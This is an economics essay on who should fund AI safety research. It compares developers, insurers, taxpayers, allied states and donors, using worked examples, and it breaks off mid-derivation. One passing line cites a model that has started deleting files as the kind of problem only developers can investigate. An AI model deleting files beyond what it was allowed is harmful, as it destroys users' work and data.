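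The results fit the argument about appropriability fairly well, but papers are a poor measure of effort. If a company keeps a method secret so that rivals can't copy it, there is no paper to count. Interpretability may rank high partly because it is safe to publish, whereas a paper on how to defend a model can also help people attack it. Delaney and colleagues left the values of the companies' leaders and staff out of the analysis. They acknowledged that all three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks, but thought that growing profits might weaken this motive. The count stopped in July 2024, long before the models now in use, so it is evidence about incentives at that time rather than today's priorities.

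### Whose view of acceptable risk decides

Managers set the safety budget, subject to whoever can replace them. Anthropic describes an unusual arrangement in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally chooses a majority of the directors. The seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters that go to stockholders. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Outsiders therefore have no vote, even though the company must legally consider their interests.

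Customers influence the budget in proportion to what they spend. Nearly 12,000 organisations each pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and two customers bring in about a fifth of its revenue. If those two asked for more safety research, managers would presumably listen. People who have never bought anything from the company could be just as exposed to a catastrophe, but they can't put pressure on it by withholding their business.

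Suppose the person who puts the risk at 0.1%, among the seven in the earlier example, runs the only AI company. This person would want to spend 0.2% of income on safety. The person who puts the risk at 10% would want to spend 15%. That person can boycott the product or sell shares in the company, but still faces the same danger as everyone else.

The people who start AI companies may also be unusually optimistic. Of the seven, the person who sees no risk has the least reason to hesitate before building the technology. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists overconfidence among the problems of a young industry with many venture-backed companies. But the heads of three leading developers have mentioned risks well above the median answer from AI researchers, so optimism can't be the whole explanation for why people build AI.

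Competition explains more of the low spending on safety. A company that moves staff and chips into safety may fall behind one that does not, and if the rival's system is just as dangerous, the move does little to reduce the risk. thezvi reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Managers can therefore be more concerned about risk than their spending suggests.

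Safety researchers inside a company have a conflict of interest. Their employer may lose months of revenue if they find that a new model is dangerous, and it decides whether they can publish, how much computing power they get and whether they keep their jobs. This doesn't mean that they hide what they find, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a reassuring result is representative of the findings or just one the company preferred to release.

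However, developers can do some things that other funders cannot easily arrange. Their staff can examine a model before anyone else has access to it, study its internal workings and change how the company trains it. They can start on a problem the week it appears, without applying for a grant, and include the fix in the next version. This advantage depends on the type of research. Delaney and colleagues point out that researchers can improve interpretability techniques without the largest models, so universities can do much of that work. Universities are less able to investigate problems in unreleased models, such as why a model has started deleting files.

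Funding by developers can also be defended as fair. Under the polluter-pays principle, those who create a danger should pay to reduce it. When developers fund safety research, the cost falls on their investors and customers, who get the profits and the services. This is an advantage when people disagree about acceptable risk, because those who doubt the danger help fund precautions only if they choose to invest in developers or buy their products. But a voluntary safety budget is a weak form of the principle. A developer that chooses how much to pay, and whose payment need not rise with the danger it creates, has less reason to reduce that danger than one that must pay for the damage.

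### Where the computing power should come from

A developer that does more safety research has to take chips from something else. The economist Li Gan considers what that should be in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a November 2026 preprint. In the scenario Gan calls full speed, capability research gets 50% of the computing power, serving customers gets 45% and safety research gets 5%. With this split, the company takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts.

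Gan uses a 75% probability that people lose control of AI during those 18 months, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A regulator then decides how much service customers may lose and tries to reduce risk as much as possible within that limit.

Taking the chips from customers reduces their service for 18 months, but capabilities still advance on schedule. Taking them from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers longer to work before each more dangerous model arrives, although people also live with each intermediate model for longer. In Gan's main case, the extra research time matters more, so a chip taken from capability research reduces the danger by 25% more than one taken from customers.

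But delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up when it is finished. Those chips could raise customers' share of computing power from 45% to 95%. Moving one percentage point of computing power out of capability research delays its completion by about three days, and halving its share from the start delays it by about four months.

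So the better source depends on how many of those freed chips customers could use. Gan assumes that the value of the service rises with the square root of the computing power behind it. In the main case, the regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the value of their service over the 18 months. Their share of the chips falls to:

45% × (1 − 0.115)² = 35.2%

When capability research finishes, the value of their service jumps by:

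√(customers' share afterwards ÷ 35.2%) − 1

If customers can use all the freed chips, their share is 95% and the jump is 64%. If they can use none, their share goes back to 45% and the jump is 13%. Gan calculates that the two sources are equally good at a jump of about 34%, or a share of 63.5%. Above this threshold, a long wait is so bad for customers that it is better to take the chips from them now. Below it, some chips should also come from capability research.

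If customers' loss of service is fixed at 11.5%, the company can raise the share of its chips used for safety research from 5% to 14.8% for the whole period, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%. Doing more of the safety research early lowers it to 51% for the same loss of service. The company then starts with more than a third of its chips in safety research and returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Early work reduces risk more because it makes every later stage safer, and customers lose less at the start, when the models are weaker and there are fewer chips. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers the probability by less than one more percentage point.

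Gan presents these percentages as results of a conditional scenario, not as estimates. If the starting risk is 25%, the same policy reduces it to 14%. If the danger continues after the 18 months, a similar policy with fixed shares leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99%. The threshold also depends on the assumptions. It can rise above 100% if extra computing power loses its value to customers faster than the square root implies, or if the permitted sacrifice is larger. A threshold above 100% means that capability research should contribute whatever customers can use. Gan also models a single company, represents its rivals only as a deadline, and measures lost service in units that have no price. The reasoning about timing and delay is more useful than the 51% figure.

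Gan applies the model to Anthropic. In the model, slowing capability research is the cheaper way to fund safety if that research starts with more than 64% of the chips, no matter how many of the freed chips customers could use. (This threshold is unrelated to the 63.5% figure, which is the customers' share after the research is finished.) Gan reports that at least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, and concludes that the company should fund extra safety work by slowing capability research.

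The accounts confirm the 73% figure. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing, of which $2.38 billion, or 27%, went on serving paying customers. The other 73% includes free access to Claude, which Tom's Hardware estimates cost up to $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. This is barely above 64%, and it includes safety research. If safety research and internal use together cost more than about $200 million, the share spent on capability research could be below 64%. Gan admits that this can't be ruled out from the accounts, and in 2025 the share not spent on serving paying customers was 62%, already below 64%. The claim about customers is therefore correct, but the conclusion about who should pay is only plausible.

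### Making developers pay for harm to outsiders

Liability gives a developer a reason to care about people who are not its customers. If a developer must compensate anyone its models injure, a study that prevents injuries saves it money. Suppose one developer creates all the danger to Ana, Ben and Cora, and each study reduces the compensation it expects to pay by the study's total value to the three of them, which is $175 for the first study. If studies cost $90 each, the developer buys three, which is the efficient number, and nobody has to collect money from Ana, Ben or Cora.

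The result depends on the developer's ability to pay. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it has too little money to cover the damages it might owe. If an accident would bankrupt the developer after it had paid half the damages, the first study would save the developer only $87.50, so it buys no studies. An expected government bailout weakens the developer's incentive to buy studies in the same way.

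Developers' ability to copy each other's research causes a similar problem, even when they are rich. If two developers each create half the danger and both could use the results, the first study saves each of them $87.50. Neither will pay for the study alone because it costs more than that, even though their combined savings are nearly twice its cost.

Compulsory insurance could help with both problems. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that the law should require a few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Each developer would then pay for the risk through a yearly premium, whether or not it could afford the damages itself. If the two developers belonged to a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, the mutual would bear all the damages, so the first study would save it the full $175. It would have reason to buy three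 studies and give the results to both members.

Insurance can also create moral hazard, making people careless because somebody else will pay for the accident. A developer that pays the same premium whatever it does has even less reason to fund safety research than one with no insurance. To counter this, insurers can charge riskier companies more, make clients pay part of each loss, inspect them, and refuse cover to those that ignore safety standards. Insurers in other industries have enforced safety codes and paid for research, but they have also underpriced risks to win business and encouraged clients to comply only superficially or hide information.

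Trout therefore favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which would have no competitors to undercut. He would bar developers from meeting the requirement through a captive, an insurance company that a developer sets up to insure itself, because only the developer's own money would back the policy. He sees less need for insurance against small risks and accidents that hurt customers, where the market already rewards care.

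An insurer also has to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. If it puts the yearly risk at 0.01% instead of 1%, it will charge about a hundredth of the premium, and a safety study will save the developer about a hundredth as much. Compulsory insurance would replace the managers' opinion of the danger with the insurer's. This is an improvement because the insurer has money at stake and no product to launch, but Ana and Cora may both think its estimate absurd.

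The incentive also extends only to damages the insurer can pay. The table shows how many studies the mutual would buy if it could pay only part of the damages.

| Share of damages it can pay | Saving from first study | Second | Third | Fourth | Studies bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $175 | $135 | $95 | $60 | 3 |
| 60% | $105 | $81 | $57 | $36 | 1 |
| 50% | $87.50 | $67.50 | $47.50 | $30 | 0 |
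| None | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | 0 |

A pandemic or a long power grid failure could cost more than any insurer holds. Insurance could not cover human extinction either, because nobody would be left to make a claim or pay one. Developers with good insurance might still fund some research that helps prevent extinction, since methods for controlling an AI system could also prevent smaller accidents that an insurer would have to pay for. They would have no such reason to fund research that is useful only against the largest catastrophes.

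## Funding by taxpayers, and the comparison with defence

A government can pay for research that no developer or insurer has a reason to fund, because it can tax the people who would otherwise free-ride. The three studies that Ana, Ben and Cora should buy cost $270, and a tax of $90 per person would cover them. But they would not all agree to the tax. If everyone pays $30 towards each study, Ana wants none, because even the first is worth only $25 to her. Ben wants two, and Cora wants all four.

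### How a vote sets the amount

In *Toward a Theory of the Voluntary Non-Profit Sector in a Three-Sector Economy* (1972), the American economist Burton Weisbrod explains how a government handles this kind of disagreement. He assumes that taxes do not match benefits, so hardly anyone pays exactly what one more unit of a public good is worth to them. He also assumes that a political process, such as a majority vote, sets one amount of the good for everybody.

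In his illustration, seven people, ranked by how much they want, pay the same tax for each unit. A proposal to buy a little more passes as long as at least four want more, so the amount rises until it reaches what the fourth person wants. Every proposal after that fails, because three people want less, three want more, and the fourth, who is the median voter, votes against any change.

Ben is the median voter in the group of three, so the group votes to buy two studies. These are worth $310 in total and cost $180, a gain of $130. That is only $5 short of the best possible result and well above the $85 the group gains when Cora buys one study alone. But Ana pays $60 for studies worth $40 to her, so she would have been better off with no research.

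Ben might not vote for the tax either. He gains $30 from it, but he would gain $50 if Cora bought the first study and he paid nothing. If he expects her to do that, he will join Ana in voting the tax down, which is a way of free-riding, just as refusing to give is.

The earlier example had seven people with equal incomes, whose estimates of the risk range from 0% to 10%. The median voter puts the risk at 0.5%, so the vote sets spending at about 0.9% of income. Proposals to raise spending to 1.8% or cut it to 0.2% would each lose by four votes to three. Averaging the seven beliefs gave 4.1%.

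Voting gives a lower share than averaging beliefs because it doesn't reflect how much more the worried people want. If the most worried person's belief rose from 10% to 50%, the share based on averaged beliefs would rise to about 13%, but the vote would still give 0.9%. Voting tends to fund too little when a minority wants far more than everyone else, and surveys of AI researchers suggest this pattern because their means are above their medians. If a minority wanted far less than everyone else, voting could fund too much.

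The 0.9% figure also depends on Jones's simple rule. Under his fuller model, the same seven people would vote for 8.3%, but public funding would disappear if the median voter's belief fell from 0.5% to 0.1%.

People who want less than the government provides can move to another country or try to change the policy, and Weisbrod saw few other options for them. Those who want more can also set up a smaller unit of government, buy private substitutes or form a voluntary organisation. Moving is a poor remedy for AI risk, because someone who leaves the country stops paying the tax but still faces the danger. Fewer people need any of these remedies when the population is more alike.

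### Taxes matched to benefit

In principle, a government could satisfy everyone by charging each person a different price. Economists call these Lindahl prices, after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl. The prices add up to the cost of the good, and at their own price each person wants the same amount of it as everyone else.

For the three safety studies, the prices could be $4 per study for Ana, $18 for Ben and $68 for Cora, which add up to $90. Ana wants the third study because it is worth $5 to her, but not the fourth, which is worth nothing to her. Ben wants the third, which is worth $20 to him, but not the fourth, which is worth $10. Cora wants the third, which is worth $70 to her, but not the fourth, which is worth $50. All three would therefore vote for exactly three studies.

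| | Studies | Ana gains | Ben gains | Cora gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora buys alone | 1 | $25 | $50 | $10 | $85 |
| Majority vote, equal tax | 2 | −$20 | $30 | $120 | $130 |
| Efficient level, equal tax | 3 | −$45 | $20 | $160 | $135 |
| Efficient level, Lindahl prices | 3 | $33 | $56 | $46 | $135 |

The tax office, however, has to ask people what the studies are worth to them. Suppose Cora claims to value each study as much as Ben does. The reported values then add up to $125 for the first study, $95 for the second and $45 for the third, so the office buys two. For each study, it might charge Ana $14 and Ben and Cora $38 each. Cora pays $76 for two studies that are really worth $180 to her, so she gains $104, compared with $46 if she had told the truth.

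Ben has the same temptation. If he and Cora both claimed to care as little as Ana does, the first study would appear to be worth $75 to the group, and the office would buy none. Setting a tax that doesn't depend on people's answers doesn't solve the problem either, because people then have a reason to exaggerate. With an equal tax of $30 per study, Cora could claim that the fourth study is worth $1,000 to her without raising her tax per study.

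Weisbrod therefore left benefit taxes out of his model because they were unavailable in practice. He added that people may not know their own valuations. This seems especially likely with AI, since few voters have had to decide what a small reduction in the risk of extinction is worth to them. A government can observe some of the things that affect willingness to pay, such as income. Richer people will generally pay more for safety, and an income tax charges them more. But the government cannot observe whether someone puts the risk at 0.1% or 10%, and if it taxed people more for reporting a higher risk, they would have a good reason to understate it.

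### When voters do not decide directly

Voters rarely choose a research budget directly. They elect representatives who decide thousands of questions at once. Weisbrod quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who called the link between individual preferences and social decisions "tenuous, though by no means completely absent". Voters may not even know who will pay for a programme.

Majority voting also may not settle the choice when people are deciding more than how much to spend. Suppose the three people must choose between interpretability research, tests for dangerous capabilities, and no research. Ana prefers no research, then tests, then interpretability. Ben prefers tests, then interpretability, then no research. Cora prefers interpretability, then no research, then tests, because she fears that the test questions will leak. Tests beat interpretability by two votes to one, interpretability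 beats no research, and no research beats tests, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner.

Strong feelings can move the result away from the median. Weisbrod thought the result might follow the average preference instead if each person's influence grew with their "squawk", meaning how intensely they object to the present tax and amount. For the seven people, the average preferred share is about 3.8%, close to the 4.1% from averaged beliefs. The two most worried people are also furthest from the 0.9% that the vote gives, so they have the most to complain about. Louder complaints would improve the result here, but only because the people who care most happen to want more spending.

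Organised lobbying depends on money as well as feeling. Ten million people who would each gain a dollar from a study have little reason to contact a politician about it, while a developer with billions at stake can pay someone to. Developers would probably welcome publicly funded research they could use for free, but they have more reason to resist research that could delay a product, such as independent tests before release. Lobbying might therefore distort what a government funds more than how much it spends, though this argument doesn't establish how strong the pressure would be.

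A legislature can instead leave the decision to an expert agency. For the seven people, an agency that put the risk at 1% would spend 1.8% of their income, and one that put it at 5% would spend 8.3%. Delegation can therefore change the amount more than the choice of voting rule does. It also lets a government take values from citizens and probabilities from experts, much as Gilboa and colleagues recommend combining the two separately. But Field's survey showed that experts disagree too, so whoever appoints them largely determines the agency's estimate.

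### The cost-benefit case for large spending

US agencies already have a method for deciding how much to spend on saving lives. They estimate how much people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying, often by looking at the extra wages paid for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that this method justifies governments spending far more on preventing catastrophes than they do now, even ignoring the benefits to future generations.

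They consider nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (5% for nuclear war, 3% for engineered pandemics and 10% for AI), they calculate a combined risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An American's average chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

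Shulman and Thornley estimate that a set of precautions costing less than $400 billion would lower the ten-year risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe that killed 5 billion of 9 billion people would kill five-ninths of Americans, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, this gives:

0.055% × 330 million = 181,500 lives

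181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

They then suppose that the government pays at once but the benefit comes only after ten years, and discount it at 7% a year:

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

The precautions are therefore worth more than they cost. This would still be true if the government counted only Americans alive today, who receive about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion. The $7 million figure is also the low end of the Department of Transportation's range. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3% and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

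The least well-supported number is the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours and consider whether the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They find this plausible, but they are relying on judgement rather than measurement.

Most of the $400 billion would go on biosecurity, including vaccines, protective equipment and a network that searches waterways and sewage for new pathogens. Up to $10 billion over the decade would go on AI safety and governance together. If each reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, this $10 billion would pay for itself by cutting the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, which is a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

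The lower a person's estimate of the risk, the more effective they must believe the spending would be. Someone who puts the ten-year risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% has to think the money would remove about 0.15% of that risk, while someone who puts it at 0.01% has to think it would remove 15%, which is much harder to believe. Someone who sees no risk will not support spending any amount.

Jones thinks the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year, on reducing AI risk, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). Shulman and Thornley's AI budget is far smaller, at about $1 billion a year. The two figures come from different questions. Shulman and Thornley estimate the cost of a list of measures that a government could start now and ask whether they are worth buying, whereas Jones assumes a relationship between spending and risk and asks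 how much to spend.

The gap also shows that people who disagree greatly about the right budget can still agree to increase a small one. Under Jones's simple rule, even the person who puts the risk at 0.01% would want the United States to spend over $5 billion a year, so six of the seven would vote to spend $1 billion. In his fuller model, three of the seven would want to spend nothing, but the other four would still pass the proposal.

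Shulman and Thornley also set a limit on what governments should do to reduce the risk of extinction. Some longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, believe that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. A government that acted on this belief would impose almost any burden on people alive now to reduce the risk of extinction slightly. It might cut pensions and medical care, pay scientists to abandon slightly risky technologies, or keep people in sealed underground colonies so that they could rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley call this policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that a government could not adopt it and keep the support of most citizens.

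They think longtermists lose little by accepting ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the best precautions already pass its test and further spending does less good. For example, if the risk of an engineered pandemic is 1% and two measures would each halve it, the first removes 0.5 percentage points and the second only 0.25.

Jones's fuller model partly supports this claim. The best policy for people alive today costs 15.8% of GDP a year and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Counting one future generation raises the best level of spending to 29.5%, which lowers the risk to 0.56%. The selfish policy achieves about three-quarters of the larger reduction for a little over half the money, so "almost as much" is a slight exaggeration, at least on these assumptions.

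Future generations would still count to the extent that citizens want to pay to protect them. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for shelters that could help humanity recover from a catastrophe, Shulman and Thornley would have the government spend $1.65 billion a year on them. Longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more, but should not lobby the government to spend more than people are willing to pay. If they do, other citizens may fear that longtermists would misuse any power they gained, and may refuse to cooperate on measures that benefit everyone.

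This compromise protects citizens from paying for a moral view that few of them hold, but it doesn't settle their disagreement about the danger. A cost-benefit analysis uses one probability for everybody, so a person who thinks that probability absurd will still object to the tax. In the United States, the method also has less authority over research budgets than over regulations. Executive orders require agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of major regulations, but Congress decides how much money the agencies get, and politicians have little to gain from preventing disasters that most voters never think about.

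### Why the state pays for defence

Citizens disagree about defence at least as deeply as they do about AI. A pacifist may think the army makes war more likely, while a neighbour thinks it should be twice the size, and both pay for it through their taxes. If disagreement alone were a good reason against state funding, defence would be among the first things to leave to donors.

Scale is one reason why donors don't fund national defence. In 1964 the United States spent 9% of its national product on defence, far more than any donor could provide. Safety research can start much smaller, with a single study or a grant to one university group. The argument from scale applies to safety research only if it needs more than donors can give. They could conceivably provide $1 billion a year, but not the $310 billion that Jones recommends.

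Compulsory funding matters for defence because a large country has millions of potential free-riders, and no one person's contribution makes a noticeable difference to the army. The same reason applies almost unchanged to safety research.

The case for secrecy in defence applies only partly to AI safety research. An army loses much of its advantage if an enemy knows its plans, and a state can protect them by classifying documents, vetting staff and punishing leaks. A few kinds of safety research need similar protection, such as tests that reveal how to make a pathogen. But most safety research is more useful when other people can check it and build on it, and a state would lose much of that benefit if it kept all of it as secret as a weapons programme.

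Weisbrod adds that private weapons are poor substitutes for public ones. Many public goods have private versions that give the buyer more control. A ship can carry radar instead of relying on a lighthouse, and a household can buy locks and a dog to supplement the police. But a handgun is no substitute for a hydrogen bomb, and society has apparently decided that private buyers should not have devastating weapons at any price.

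This argument only partly applies to AI. A company can buy better defences against AI-assisted hacking, but nobody can buy private protection from an AI system that threatens all of humanity. Most people would object to private citizens owning bombs, but not to private citizens paying for safety research. A citizen who wants more defence than the median voter cannot buy the navy a submarine, but one who wants more interpretability research can fund it, and everyone benefits.

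An army also needs a single command, because two generals with different plans for the same border could undermine each other. Research doesn't need one, and since nobody knows which approach to controlling advanced AI will work, it helps to have several funders who disagree and back different approaches.

The argument from compulsion is therefore the strongest one that safety research shares with defence. It supports some public funding, but doesn't require the state to be the only funder, as it nearly is for armies.

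### Sharing the cost between countries

No one can tax states the way a state taxes its citizens. Military allies have the same problem, because an army that deters an attack on one ally usually also protects the others. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) used the theory of public goods to explain why large allies pay more than their share.

They imagine two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose Big Atlantis would buy ten divisions on its own and Little Atlantis would buy four. Once the two are allies, Little Atlantis already has the protection of ten divisions, and an eleventh is worth less to it than it costs. So Little Atlantis buys none, and Big Atlantis pays for all ten. The total is too small, for the same reason that Cora stops at one study.

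The result is less extreme if free protection makes Little Atlantis feel richer, since it may put some of the money it saves back into defence. In an all-out war, a country may even put all of it back. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944, even though the United States added more and more strength to the same side.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on 14 NATO members, using 1964 figures. They ranked the countries by national product and by the share of it they spent on defence. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.49. The United States ranked first on both measures and Luxembourg last. The main exception was Portugal, which had the second smallest economy but spent the second largest share. Portugal was fighting an independence movement in Angola, which had little to do with protecting its allies. Without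 Portugal, the correlation is about 0.73.

NATO's members agreed in advance what percentage each would pay for shared supply depots and pipelines, so a country that wanted another pipeline did not have to buy it alone. For these facilities the pattern reversed, and smaller economies tended to pay a larger share of their income (a correlation of −0.54). Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledge that this is partly because the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually belonged to the host countries. The comparison suggests that the agreement mattered, but it doesn't separate the agreement's effect from the effect of owning the facilities.

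Their remedy is for allies to share the cost of each additional unit in proportion to what it is worth to them. If Ana, Ben and Cora were countries, they could agree to pay $4, $18 and $68 towards every study. Cora would no longer stop at one study, because the second and third would cost her $68 each instead of $90. These are the Lindahl prices again, and they may work better between countries than between citizens, because a few governments can bargain face to face and know roughly how rich each country is, though not how worried it is.

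Such an agreement would also make larger projects worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, this is worth only $646 billion to the United States, too little to justify funding it alone, but a group of countries could gain by sharing the cost.

The model is only a rough guide to AI. In *A simple and untraditional analysis of western alliance burden‐sharing*, Boyer (1990) lists four assumptions behind it: that defence is a pure public good, that allies decide without consulting each other, that they produce only one public good, and that they are all equally efficient at producing it. Safety research fits none of these well. Some of it mainly helps domestic companies, governments consult each other about it, it includes several different goods, and a country with leading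 laboratories can probably get more from the same money than one without them.

Still, the countries with the most at stake seem likely to pay for most of the research and together fund too little of it, as the theory predicts. Olson and Zeckhauser thought appeals to fairness would not change this, since small countries spend little out of self-interest. Governments contribute more when they also get something for themselves, as Portugal did. A state might fund more safety research if the research also helped its own AI industry, but it would then tend to choose the research that helped that industry most.

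### What governments spend on asteroids

Asteroid defence resembles AI safety more than military defence does, because there is no enemy and a failure could kill people everywhere. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, uses it to test whether governments spend as much as Jones's reasoning implies they should. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of nearby asteroids 140 metres or more across by 2020, but at first provided little money. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path.

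Judith Chevalier, an economist, puts the yearly chance of an asteroid strike that is fatal to the United States or a substantial part of it at about 2.4 in a million. She guesses that NASA's programme halved this, which reduces the risk by about 12 in a million over ten years. With a population of 340 million and a generous estimate of $3 billion for the cost, the price of each life saved is:

$3 billion ÷ (0.000012 × 340 million) ≈ $0.75 million

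Jones would allow ten times as much. He values the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at $10 million, but the danger in his model comes ten years later, when 30 of those years are left, so the value falls to $7.5 million.

Chevalier reads the $0.75 million as the value that the government implicitly placed on an American life. This assumes that another $3 billion would have saved as many lives as the first. If the first $3 billion bought the cheapest improvements and the next would have achieved much less, the government may have been right to stop, even if it valued a life at $7.5 million. She recognises this, and notes that the programme may also have succeeded better than anyone expected. But she counts only ten years of benefits, although she treats the reduction as permanent. Over twenty years, the cost would be less than $0.4 million per life. The finding that spending is low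 looks sounder than the exact figure.

Voter opposition does not explain it. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey cited by Chevalier, 60% of American adults said asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% said NASA should not do it. People may care less about extinction than the sum of individual deaths suggests, or they may find very small probabilities hard to judge. Like the poll on an off switch for AI, the survey doesn't show how much people would pay.

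She expects AI to be harder than asteroid defence. Astronomers can track an asteroid and revise its chance of hitting the Earth as they learn more. The chance for one asteroid, 2024 YR4, peaked at about 3% in February 2025, and further observations soon ruled out a serious threat. No similar measurement can settle an argument about AI, so voters cannot easily tell whether their government is spending enough. In September 2025 she noted that Congress and the President had kept money for asteroid defence in the 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk.

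Countries also free-ride on asteroid defence. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and the rest of the world spends almost nothing. If the United States slowed its AI development to reduce the danger, a poorer country might see a chance to catch up and take greater risks. Asteroid defence doesn't have this problem, because nobody profits from making an impact more likely.

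Donors have tried to fill the gap. In 2012 the B612 Foundation, an American non-profit, announced that it would use donations to build Sentinel, a space telescope for finding dangerous asteroids. It needed roughly $450 million, raised only a small part, and later gave up the project. NASA took on the task with a publicly funded telescope, NEO Surveyor. The failure suggests that even a popular cause with a clear plan can struggle to raise a large sum from donors, though a telescope is unusually difficult to fund this way because it can't find any asteroids until it is finished. A programme of safety studies that raised half its budget could still pay for some of the studies.

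## Funding by donors, and the comparison with other charity

People who want more safety research than the government funds can pay for more themselves. Weisbrod based his theory of charity on this option, and the argument that disagreement about a public good is a reason to fund it outside the state comes from that theory.

### From disagreement to donations

Weisbrod argued that people who want more of a public good than the vote provides can form a voluntary organisation to supply more of it. What they supply is also a public good, so it substitutes for extra public spending. He therefore expected voluntary organisations to supply a larger share of public goods where people disagree more about how much to provide. If everyone wanted the same amount, the vote would provide it and donors would have no reason to add more.

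Religion is Weisbrod's best example. A church is a public good for people of its faith and worth little to anyone else. In Spain and Ireland, where nearly everybody shared one religion when he was writing in 1972, the state apparently gave churches a lot of support. In the United States, no single faith could have won a majority for public money, so believers paid for their own churches.

Weisbrod's theory mainly predicts who will pay. To conclude that donors should pay for AI safety research instead of the state, one also has to believe that this would be fairer and that donors would give enough.

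The claim about fairness is appealing. Under the equal tax, Ana paid $60 for two studies worth $40 to her. If donors had funded the same studies, she would have paid nothing and would have had little reason to complain, as long as the research did her no harm.

The claim about the amount is harder to defend. Once voters have funded two studies, Cora is free to buy the third, but she doesn't because it costs $90 and is worth only $70 to her. The comparison with churches overstates how much donors would give, because a congregation enjoys most of what it pays for and can see which members give, whereas a safety study protects people who have never heard of the donor.

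### Charity before the state

If donors respond to demand that a majority does not yet share, they should usually fund a good before the state does. At first only a few people want the good, so voters set public spending on it at zero and those few people pay for it themselves. The state takes over, or joins in, when enough other people come to want it.

Weisbrod found some support for this in sixteenth-century England, where the government provided very little apart from defence. Private philanthropists paid for schools, hospitals, toll-free roads, bridges, fire-fighting equipment, drainage canals, waterworks, docks, libraries, and the care of prisoners and the poor. Almost all of these later became ordinary government responsibilities. Some of the same private interests also pressed the central government to take on projects, as one would expect from people paying for things that others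 used for free.

Weisbrod called this a fragment of evidence, and it is a weak test of his explanation. Most people in Tudor England could not vote, so the lack of public hospitals is little evidence of what a median voter wanted. The state may have been too poor or too badly organised to build them.

Salamon and Toepler (2015), in *Government–Nonprofit Cooperation*, offer another explanation for the same sequence. They argue that voluntary groups tend to act first because they are easy to start. Before a government can act, people have to gather information, rouse the public, persuade officials, and draft and pass a law. A few committed people can begin almost immediately. On this account, donors would come first even if everybody wanted the same amount, so disagreement would explain little of the sequence.

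American donors did not always act alone in the early days, either. Salamon and Toepler point out that the Massachusetts legislature created Harvard College, the country's oldest nonprofit, and supported it for much of its early life with a tax on corn. In 1898, private charities received 60% of what New York City spent on the care of paupers and prisoners. *Of Market Failure, Voluntary Failure, and Third-Party Government* (Salamon 1987) describes how, by the 1980s, American governments paid for more human services through nonprofits than through their own agencies. This history supports the claim that donors can start things early, which is useful when a danger is new, but it gives much less support to the idea that donors go on to pay for them without the state.

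### What the most worried person would give

Under the vote, each of the seven people with equal incomes pays about 0.9% of their income, which totals 6.2% of one person's income. If their beliefs were averaged instead, each would pay 4.1%, which totals 28.7% of one income. The vote therefore raises 22% of what averaging would.

Now suppose that all seven are selfish, meaning that they value safety research only for their own survival. Each of them gets less from giving a dollar than from paying a dollar in tax, because the tax also takes a dollar from the other six and so raises seven dollars for research, while the gift adds only one.

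Write *X* for total spending on research and *c* for what the giver has left to consume. One more dollar raises the total by a fraction 1/*X*. Under Jones's simple rule, this lowers the risk by 0.01 × risk ÷ *X*, and the giver's life is worth 180*c*. The giver stops when the last dollar buys exactly a dollar's worth of safety:

0.01 × risk × 180*c* ÷ *X* = 1

so *X* = 0.01 × risk × 180 × *c*

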